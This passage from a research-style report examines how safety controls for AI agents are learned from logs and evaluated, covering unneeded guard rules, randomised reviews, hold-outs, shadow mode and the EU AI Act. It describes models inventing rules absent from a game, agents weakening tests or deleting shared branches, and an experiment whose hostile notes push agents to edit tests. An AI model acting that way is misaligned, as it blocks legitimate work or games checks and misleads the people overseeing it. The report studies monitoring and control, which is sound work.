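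The models that added the guard without cause typically explained that a square can't be played twice. Many board games have that rule, but this one didn't, and the record tagged every repeated move as legal. Patterns that didn't resemble a familiar rule never led models to add a guard without cause.

Two small changes to the prompt each reduced the 15 cases to zero. One added a sentence stating that the tags covered every rule of the game. The other replaced the original instruction, which described the games as "failing" and asked for guards to remove the failures, with a neutral request for whatever guards the games warranted, and no model then added the castling guard. A team that gives a model a folder labelled "incidents" and asks for rules is giving an instruction closer to the original one.

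The overall rate of 25% is a poor guide to other models. One model, GLM-5.1, accounted for 11 of the 15 cases, and two models never made the mistake. Three models tested later made it in 2 of 36 runs. None of the eight models came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. GLM-5.1, however, made the mistake in 11 of 12 runs with repeated squares and 0 of 12 without a pattern, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

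The unnecessary guard did no damage in this game, because the only move it would have blocked never occurred. A guard that did what the models described would have blocked legal moves. The log would then record those moves as blocked "violations", and a team that counted blocks as failures would take them as proof that the guard was needed.

### Why unnecessary rules stay

*Phantom Guardrails* also tested models that proposed guards over several rounds, with each accepted guard kept permanently. The software scored each set of guards by the share of games left without a failure, and accepted any addition that didn't lower the score. The games contained only legal moves, so the score was already perfect and an unnecessary guard could not change it.

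The castling guard was present in 1 of 60 runs after the first round, then in 8, 10 and 11 after the next three. The instruction was neutral and each prompt showed the perfect score, but being asked repeatedly what to add seems to have been enough for some models to add the guard.

If the guard enters with probability q in each round and never leaves, the chance that it is present after k rounds is

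1 − (1 − q)ᵏ.

The measured q was 0.05, which gives 19% after four rounds, close to the observed 18%. It would give 46% after twelve, but this extrapolation is doubtful because new cases had already fallen from seven in the second round to one in the fourth, and two models accounted for 10 of the 11 cases. Other models may never add the guard.

Accepting only additions that raise the score partly solved the problem. This rule rejects an unnecessary guard proposed alone, but when some games contained real failures, 2 of 60 runs adopted the castling guard in a package with useful guards. No run adopted it when the model had to cite, for each guard, a game with a real failure that the guard would remove, and the software checked the citation. All 60 runs still adopted the useful guards. This check required software that could determine with certainty whether a violation had occurred, which few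 teams have.

Allowing removals also helps, but depends on good evidence about what each rule does. In a related experiment, models that saw an accurate record of each guard's benefit removed useless guards 94% of the time. When the record wrongly listed a useful guard as having no benefit, they removed that guard 96% of the time. A count of completed harm can also make a useful guard appear to have no benefit, as it did for the branch rule in the earlier example. Governor's threshold tuning has a similar weakness because it lacks comparable runs without the nudge.

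*Self-Improving AI Coding Agents Through Accumulated Behavioral Rules* (Aggarwal and Ghalaty, 2026), by two Microsoft authors, describes a rule set in production use that mostly grows. Coding agents load a shared file of written rules at the start of each session. When an engineer accepts a reviewer's comment about a mistake that could recur, the team adds a rule. The file grew from 5 behavioural rules to 18 in three weeks. The team sometimes refined rules, but its stated principle was not to remove them.

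Human reviewers supplied 7 of the 18 rules. The others came from automated review, the agents' own analysis and production errors. Reviewers read the code itself, so they can find mistakes that no existing rule mentions. They can also see when a rule is wrong, because the rules are only advice and code written under them still reaches review. One early rule required agents to close every disposable resource after use, but a later rule prohibited them from closing network clients that the framework manages. A code review exposed the conflict, and the team narrowed the first rule.

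Aggarwal and Ghalaty report that none of nine kinds of mistake recurred in 74 "exposures" after the team wrote rules against them. They count each later session as an exposure, whether or not the agent had an opportunity to make the mistake. The 74 exposures came from only 11 sessions, because each session counted once for every rule already in place. Five of the sessions were code reviews or incident investigations, which offer fewer chances to write bad code. If a mistake normally occurred in one session in ten, there would be a 43% chance of not seeing it in eight sessions even if the rule did nothing. Aggarwal and Ghalaty acknowledge that the study had no comparison group of agents without the rules.

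Some newer systems are designed to shrink or reorganise their rule sets. *VEPA* (Nguyen, Miculicich et al., 2026) can delete, rewrite, split and merge rules. It lets a rule make decisions only once enough evidence supports it, and withdraws that permission if later feedback contradicts the rule. *LiSA* (Kim, Miculicich et al., 2026) rebuilds its rules from all past user reports at each update, because adding new rules to the existing set would leave overlapping rules that depend on the order in which the reports arrived.

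LiSA also distinguishes a rule that has been right once from one that has been right many times. It estimates a general rule's reliability cautiously, using the low end of a Beta(1 + s, 1 + c) distribution, where s is the number of reports in the rule's favour and c the number against. With no reports against a rule, the 5th percentile is 0.22 after one favourable report and 0.76 after ten. But a rule that wrongly refuses an action loses support only if someone reports the mistake. Both systems learned from benchmark data with known correct answers, so their tests don't show how often users would report such mistakes.

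### Learning again under the new rules

*AIR*, which writes a blocking rule in response to an incident, reports the closest thing to a controlled test of the full loop. Agents first attempted a sample of risky tasks with no learned rules. AIR wrote rules from the resulting incidents and enforced them while the agents repeated the tasks. It then revised the rules after any new incidents and ran a third round.

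| Agent | Tasks | Incidents, round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Final number of rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 100 | 54 | 6 | 0 | 9 |
| Simulated household robot | 100 | 67 | 5 | 2 | 11 |
| Web browser | 50 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 6 |

The rules stopped most of the incidents that had prompted them. But the agents repeated the tasks from which AIR had learned, so the results are weak evidence about new kinds of failure. A rule that blocked every plan would also have brought the incidents to zero. Elsewhere the paper reports no false alarms on 85 safe tasks, but that test counted how often AIR mistook a safe task for an incident, not how often the learned rules blocked a safe plan. The later rounds also had no parallel group without rules, and nobody measured what the blocked plans would have done.

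| Study | New runs under the learned rules? | Further rules learned from those runs? | Parallel runs without the rules? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoSpec | No | No | No |
| *AgentGuard* | Yes | No | Yes |
| *Phantom Guardrails* | No, the recorded games never changed | No | No |
| Aggarwal and Ghalaty | Yes | Yes | No |
| *AIR* | Yes | Yes | No |

A literature search in early December 2026 found no experiment that repeated this loop over several rounds while tracking the true rate of each kind of failure. Such a study may still exist, because systems that repeatedly revise their controls are appearing quickly. Recent examples include EVOLVE, from *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), and *SafeCoEvo* (2026), which updates two kinds of control from shared deployment experience.

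*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a control that developers retrain in rounds for production use. A new version goes live only if it scores at least 95 out of 100 on the latest type of threat and, to guard against forgetting old threats, loses no more than 5 points on any earlier type. However, these scores come from a fixed set of labelled test cases, so they can't measure how the new version changes the agent's behaviour or the next log once it goes live.

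The missing experiment could start with an agent whose failures are known in advance, such as the one that deletes branches and weakens tests equally often. A program would learn rules from the log, enforce them while collecting new runs, and repeat the process for perhaps ten rounds. A second group of agents would do the same tasks without rules, and researchers would run each blocked action in a copy of the environment to see what it would have done. They could then compare the failures in each log with the agents' actual failures, and check whether new rules increasingly targeted failures that earlier rules already caught.

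The 600 runs in AgentGuard's evaluation cost about $96, so running the agents for ten rounds of that size would cost less than $1,000. Most of the expense would come from checking the results, since three people reviewed each of the 600 runs.

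## Randomised interventions and independent checks on the log

When Meta switched Wink on for half of its traffic, the comparison showed that the control helped on average, but not which of its nudges helped or whether some did harm. *Knowing When to Intervene* describes an experiment that can distinguish such effects, in which a team at Stanford University randomised single steps instead of whole runs. Each time the agent reached a point where a control could act, software chose at random whether it would.

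### A coin toss at every step

One benchmark in the study simulates a shop's customer service, where the agent looks up accounts and changes orders with tool calls. When the agent proposes a call, such as cancelling an order, the software records the proposal and the run so far, then tosses the coin. If it lands heads, a stronger model reviews the call and can approve it, replace it or suggest a question for the customer. Otherwise, the call runs as proposed. The software tosses again at the next tool call, and at the end of the run the benchmark scores whether the task succeeded.

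Because the toss doesn't depend on the run, reviewed and unreviewed cancellations come from similar runs on average. The two groups of runs have also lasted equally long by the time of the toss, which removes the immortal time bias in Governor's figures. For example, a run that fails at its second step never reaches a toss at its fifth, so it isn't counted in either group at the fifth step.

The software has to record the proposal before the toss. If a team grouped runs by a later event, such as whether the agent cancelled the order, the review might have influenced that event, which would bias the comparison again.

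### One review, three effects

How much a review helps depends on what happens after it. The Stanford team therefore defines the effect of an intervention relative to a policy π (pi), a rule that decides whether to intervene at each later step:

effect at history h = average of Y(1; π) − Y(0; π) over runs with history h.

Y is the final outcome, for example 1 if the task succeeds and 0 if it fails. Y(1; π) is the outcome if the software intervenes now, and Y(0; π) is the outcome if it doesn't, with the software following π afterwards in both cases. Each run shows only one of these outcomes, so an experiment can estimate only the average difference between them.

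The study estimates three effects. For order cancellations, they are:

- the effect of reviewing this cancellation when coin tosses decide all later reviews
- the effect of reviewing this cancellation when there are no later reviews
- the gain from reviewing every cancellation, compared with never reviewing anything.

Suppose the agent has copied an order number wrongly, and there will be one more chance to review its work before the task ends. Any review would catch the mistake. If a coin flip decides whether the later review happens, reviewing now raises the chance of success by only 50 percentage points, because the later review would rescue half of the runs that weren't reviewed now. With no later review, reviewing now raises the chance by 100 points. A team that wants to know whether one careful review is enough needs the second figure, because the first would underestimate the review's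 value.

Randomised runs provide little direct evidence about what happens without reviews. A run with ten tool calls has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting no review at all, so 2,280 such runs would include only about two. The Stanford team therefore uses a statistical model to predict a review's effect from features of the run so far, such as the proposed tool and any earlier errors. If a run succeeded after a review that the policy would not have made, and the model estimates that the review raised the chance of success by 5 percentage points, the run counts as 0.95 of a success. These estimates are reliable only if the model predicts the effects of reviews well.

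### Weighting by a known chance

Estimating the effect with random later reviews doesn't require such a model. If a fair coin decided each review, the team could subtract the success rate after unreviewed calls from the rate after reviewed ones. If the chance of review varied, this subtraction could mislead, because a team that reviewed 90% of order changes and 10% of lookups would mostly be comparing changes with lookups. The team can correct this by dividing each outcome by the chance that its call got the treatment it did (review or no review), the same correction used for police patrols and released payments.

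To make the estimate less noisy, the study uses a model trained on other runs to predict each step's chance of success with and without a review. The estimate for a step starts with the difference between these two predictions. The study then divides the prediction error by the probability that the step would be assigned as it was, to review or no review. It adds the result for reviewed steps and subtracts it for unreviewed ones.

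Suppose reviews really raise success from 60% to 80%, but the model predicts a rise from 60% to only 70%. In 1,000 steps with a fair coin, the estimates would be:

| Step | Number | Estimate for each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed, task succeeds | 400 | 0.10 + 0.30 / 0.5 = 0.70 | 280 |
| Reviewed, task fails | 100 | 0.10 − 0.70 / 0.5 = −1.30 | −130 |
| Not reviewed, task succeeds | 300 | 0.10 − 0.40 / 0.5 = −0.70 | −210 |
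| Not reviewed, task fails | 200 | 0.10 + 0.60 / 0.5 = 1.30 | 260 |

The total is 200, or 0.20 per step, which is the true effect even though the model predicted 0.10. A bad prediction makes the estimate noisier but doesn't bias it, provided the team knows the chance of review. The doubly robust correction that failed in the lending simulation belongs to the same family of methods, but in that simulation a fixed threshold gave some applicants no chance of acceptance.

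### Results on three benchmarks

| Benchmark | Agents | Runs | What the coin decided | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench Retail, a simulated shop | GPT-5 nano, Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2,280 per agent | Review a tool call or run it directly | Task success |
| ToolSandbox, a simulated phone | GPT-5 nano, Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3,096 per agent | Review a tool call or run it directly | Score with partial credit |
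| ImpossibleBench, coding problems | Qwen3.5 Flash | 1,218 | Hostile or neutral note after a failed attempt | Rule violation |

In the shop, reviews helped GPT-5 nano with both lookups and changes. The benefit was clear for cancelling orders and changing items, but not for changing payments. For Claude Haiku 5.5, reviewing lookups made almost no difference on average, but reviewing one kind of lookup, requests for account details, did help. A team that saw only the average for lookups might have switched off a useful check.

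The Stanford team also tested its estimates of policy gains. It ran the agent another 456 times under each of nine policies, such as reviewing only requests for order details, for a total of 4,104 runs. The estimates from the original 2,280 randomised runs agreed in direction with the direct results for all nine policies, and the direct result fell within the estimate's 95% interval for eight. This suggests that one set of randomised runs can be used to compare many candidate rules, at least in this simulated shop.

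On the simulated phone, reviewing GPT-5 nano's calls for time and calculations raised the score by an estimated 1.8 points (95% interval −0.2 to 3.8). For one tool in that group, which builds a timestamp from a date and time, the estimated effect was 6.9 points (1.2 to 12.6). But the study reports 49 groups of calls for this benchmark. If reviews had no effect on any of them, two or three intervals would still be expected to exclude zero by chance. The Stanford team treats such results as candidates for a separate trial.

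In the coding experiment, the intervention was an attack, a note encouraging the agent to break the rules, for example by editing the tests. The agent had up to six attempts at each problem, and some problems had contradictory tests. After each of the first five failures, a coin flip determined whether the agent saw this note or a neutral one. Editing the tests is close to failure B, the weakened tests in the earlier example.

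| Situation when the note arrived | Rise in violations, percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| After the first failed attempt | 3.3 | 0.6 to 6.1 |
| After the fifth failed attempt | 9.4 | 2.9 to 15.9 |
| Fewer than 50% of tests passed | 0.3 | −1.7 to 2.2 |
| At least 80% passed, but not all | 5.7 | 2.3 to 9.2 |

The difference in effect between agents close to passing and those far from it is unlikely to be chance (p of about 0.01, if the two estimates are independent). The evidence for a difference between the first and fifth attempts is weaker (p of about 0.09). The coin decided only which note the agent saw, not which situation it was in. Runs that reach a fifth failure tend to involve harder problems, so difficulty rather than the shortage of attempts may explain the larger effect.

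All three agents were small models, and the reviewer in the shop and phone settings was the stronger GPT-6 Luna. Some of the benefit presumably came from having a better model do part of the work. Reviews may help less, or help with different things, when the agent is as capable as its reviewer.

### A rule that always fires

These methods require positivity, meaning some chance of both intervening and not intervening in every situation studied. Governor's exploration rule always issues a nudge after 12 exploratory steps in a row. The chance of no nudge at that point is zero, so the weight for a run without one would be 1 divided by zero.

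Of the 146 runs in which the rule fired, 98.6% succeeded. Without the nudge, anywhere from none to all of them might have succeeded, so from the log alone, the nudge's effect on the success rate could be anything from a loss of 1.4 percentage points to a gain of 98.6. Another year of logs would make the 98.6% estimate more precise but would not show how many runs would have succeeded without the nudge.

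A coin toss each time the rule's condition was met would have split those runs into about 73 with a nudge and 73 without. That would be enough to detect a large benefit, but not a small one. A team that trusts its rule may prefer to skip only 10% of the nudges, which exposes fewer runs to whatever the rule prevents. It would then need about 2.8 times as many runs in total to measure the effect equally precisely, because so few of them would go without a nudge.

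Runs without intervention are also useful as training data. *Learn then Bet* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that learns when to stop a failing agent. The program's rules combine simple signs, such as a repeated action and a tool error, and it stops the agent once enough evidence has built up. To learn these rules, it needs complete, uninterrupted runs, each labelled by whether an intervention was necessary. Its guarantees also assume no systematic shift between past and future runs of each type.

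In a test on coding tasks, the program saved 34% of tokens and raised the share of correct outputs from 18.3% to 21.6%. It also stopped 13.6% of the runs that needed no intervention. These figures are consistent with a test of 120 runs in which 22 succeeded and the program would have stopped 3 of those 22. Chen and colleagues could count these mistaken stops because they had the outcomes without intervention. Once the program is live, the runs it stops have no final outcome to label. To retrain it, a team would need to let a random share of runs continue past the stopping point.

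### Recovering 200 and 200

Random sampling can also correct the count of failures A and B. In the earlier example of 10,000 runs, the control blocks 180 of 200 branch deletions (A) and none of 200 weakened tests (B), and reviewers read a random 2% of the unflagged runs. Dividing what they find by 0.02 estimates the total among unflagged runs, and adding the blocks gives the number of times the agent attempted each failure:

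| | Failure A | Failure B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected finds in the 2% sample | 0.4 | 4 |
| Finds divided by 0.02 | 20 | 200 |
| Blocked and logged | 180 | 0 |
| Estimated total | 200 | 200 |

On average, this correction brings the raw log's ratio of 45 to 1 back to 1 to 1, but a team has only one sample. If its reviewers find exactly four weakened tests, the 95% interval for the number in all 10,000 runs is about 55 to 510. They also have nearly a one-in-four chance of finding two or fewer, which would give an estimate of 100 or less. Even 55, the low end of the interval, is far more than the 4 cases in the uncorrected log, so the correction is worth making, but the team can't use it to rank two failures of similar frequency.

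For failure A, each find counts as 50 unblocked cases, so the estimate of unblocked cases can never be 20. The reviewers have a two-in-three chance of finding none, in which case the team would estimate 180 deletions in total. If they found one, the estimate would be 230. Either total is fairly accurate because the control logged most of the attempts. The number that got through is much less certain, because a sample with no finds is compatible with up to about 150 of them.

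Reading more runs narrows the interval slowly. Raising the sample from 2% to 10% means reading 982 runs instead of about 196. The larger sample would include about 20 weakened tests, and the interval for the total would still run from about 120 to 310.

The team could get a more precise estimate from the same amount of reading by sampling some kinds of runs at a higher rate than others, as long as it knows each rate. Suppose 1,000 of the unflagged runs edited a test file, and these include all 200 runs that weakened a test. The team could read 15% of those 1,000 runs and 0.5% of the other 8,820, or about 194 runs in total. It would expect to find 30 of the 200 instead of 4, and would give each a weight of about 6.7. The interval would shrink to roughly 135 to 285.

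The trade-off is a less reliable count of failures among the other runs, where each failure found now has a weight of 200. If all 20 completed deletions are among those runs, the team has about a 10% chance of finding at least one, and finding just one would produce an estimate of 200 deletions. The sampling rate for these runs must also stay above zero, or the team would know nothing about failures in runs it hadn't thought suspicious.

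The calculation assumes that reviewers recognise every failure they read and that every block stopped a real attempt. If the reviewers recognise only half of the weakened tests, the estimate will be half what it should be. The team can check the reviewers by planting known failures, and check the blocks by reading a random sample of them.

### Six checks on a log

| Check | What it reveals | What it costs | What it misses |
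|---|---|---|---|
| Hold-out | How a rule changes the whole run | Harm the rule would have prevented | Effects on rare failures |
| Shadow mode | What a new rule would flag, and how those actions turn out | Computing time, and a delay before the rule protects anyone | How the agent would react to the rule |
| Random review of unflagged runs | How often failures escape the controls | Reviewers' time | Failures that are rare or hard to recognise |
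| Replay in a sandbox | What a blocked action would have done | Saved copies of the environment | Reactions of people and outside services |
| Planted failures | What share a control or reviewer catches | Work to make them realistic | How often the agent fails by itself |
| Outside testing | Weaknesses the team has overlooked | Money, and access for outsiders | How often those weaknesses matter in ordinary use |

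A hold-out can show whether the branch rule is still needed, a question on which the count of completed harm was misleading. Suppose the team switches the rule off in a random 500 of the 10,000 runs. The agent would delete shared branches in about 10 of them, or 2%, compared with 0.2% of runs with the rule on. If every deletion eventually leads to a complaint, the team can see this difference without reading any runs. The hold-out would allow about nine deletions that the rule would have prevented.

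*Knowing When to Intervene* assumes that an intervention in one run doesn't affect any other run. This may fail for agents that share a repository or keep memories. If a nudged agent saves the advice as a lesson, an agent in the hold-out group may read it later, and the nudge will look less effective than it is. Teams running such agents should randomise by repository or by user rather than by run, though they will then have fewer independent units and need more data.

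Shadow mode lets a team observe a rule before anyone depends on it. If no other control stops the actions that the new rule would block, they run and the log records their outcomes, which would be missing once the rule went live. But because the new rule doesn't refuse anything in shadow mode, the log can't show what the agent would do after a refusal. Zhao and colleagues predicted harm from runs without refusals by assuming that each refusal would end the run, and they predicted less harm than later occurred. A team can also put an existing rule into shadow mode, but this removes its protection, just as a hold-out does.

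Disagreements between a shadow rule and the active one show which cases to investigate, but they are often mistaken for an error rate. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a control that checks users' requests and the final responses of Uber's customer-facing agents. Uber runs each new policy in shadow mode on a sample of real traffic and compares its decisions with those of the active policy. Pal and colleagues warn that the disagreements don't estimate how often either policy is wrong.

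In the branch example, suppose a new version of the control would block the same 180 deletions, 15 of the 20 that now get through, and 30 harmless commands. If each of these actions is in a separate run, the two versions disagree in 45 of 10,000 runs, or 0.45%. Judging all 45 would show that the new version was right 15 times and wrong 30. But it would not reveal the 205 of the 400 failures that both versions miss, including all 200 weakened tests, which neither version looks for.

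To measure errors, Uber has a stronger model judge each sampled interaction without seeing the control's decision. Independent adjudicators then examine the cases where the model and the control disagree, and a sample of those where they agree. Uber also separates the examples that prompt a change from those that test it, and keeps near-duplicates and related conversations in the same set. Otherwise a rule written for one incident could pass a test made up of copies of that incident.

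Planted failures and outside testing both begin with someone's idea of what could go wrong. Planted failures can be too easy to catch, as auto mode's results suggested. Outside testers add ideas that the team lacks. They can also keep some of their attacks secret and use them to test a fix, as Apollo Research did.

Pal and colleagues also tested a way to catch failures without listing them. On a benchmark of 2,180 labelled messages, a list of forbidden behaviour caught 87.2% of attacks but only 14.5% of requests outside the agent's job. A list of what the agent was supposed to do caught 96.8% of the attacks and 83.3% of the out-of-scope requests. Rules learned from past incidents resemble the list of forbidden behaviour, so this result is a reason to base some rules on the agent's purpose instead. Such rules would still miss some failures. For example, a list of permitted tasks would probably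 allow a coding agent to weaken a test, because editing tests is part of its job.

### Actions too dangerous to release

Randomising seems to require letting some dangerous actions go ahead. This did no harm in the Stanford experiments because the customers, orders and phones were simulated. No responsible team would let one in twenty deletions run on a live customer database to improve its statistics.

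But a team can randomise without letting any action run unchecked, because positivity applies only to the options it wants to compare. When an agent proposes deleting a shared branch, for example, the team could randomly choose between an automatic block and review by a person who can also refuse. Comparing what happens later in the runs would show how much legitimate work the automatic block prevents and what the agent tries instead. It would not show what would happen with no control, but a team that would never remove the control doesn't need to know that.

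A team can also have a person review a random sample of blocked commands. Suppose a reviewer examines a random 45 of the 180 blocked deletions and finds that 9 targeted branches the user had clearly asked to remove. The estimated share of wrongful blocks is 20%, with a 95% interval of roughly 10% to 35%. This method avoids running dangerous commands, but it relies on the reviewer's judgement instead of an observed outcome, so it works best when the danger is visible in the command and its context.

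The team can observe an actual outcome by replaying the blocked command in a copy of the repository, restored to its state just before the block. If the agent then continues in the copy, the team can also compare its later steps with those in the original run. The team should run each replay several times, because the same agent can act differently from the same starting point. The copy must have no working passwords or network connections that would let the agent reach the real system. As with Waymo's simulated crashes, a replay is most credible for the part of the events that software can reproduce.

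Human review is the safer check when the outcome depends on a person's reaction, as with an email to a customer. Any estimate of the harm prevented will then depend heavily on the reviewer's opinion.

### The feedback-loop clause in the EU AI Act

Article 15(4) of the EU AI Act covers some of these loops, although it doesn't yet apply. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, it concerns high-risk AI systems that continue to learn after they are on the market or in use. Developers will have to remove, or at least minimise, the risk of feedback loops, in which outputs that may be biased feed into the system's later inputs. They will also have to take suitable measures against any loops that occur.

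The clause applies only to high-risk systems. A system is high-risk if it has one of the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, or if it falls under the rules for regulated products in Annex I. Annex III includes biometrics, employment, education, migration and essential services, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' summary, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). An agent that screens job applicants and automatically updates its own rules from its log would probably be covered, but an ordinary coding agent probably would not. It is unclear whether a system "continues to learn" if engineers read its log and release new rules by hand.

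The duty was due to apply from August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same dates. High-risk systems in use before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. For some products, the Commission can limit the duty where other EU safety law gives at least equivalent protection.

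The postponement, made partly because technical standards for meeting the high-risk requirements were late, left the wording of Article 15(4) unchanged. The same regulation added an article that lets companies process sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias, under strict conditions. For AI systems that aren't high-risk, the new article specifically mentions cases where outputs influence later inputs, but it permits this work without requiring it. Neither provision prescribes a method such as a hold-out or random review.
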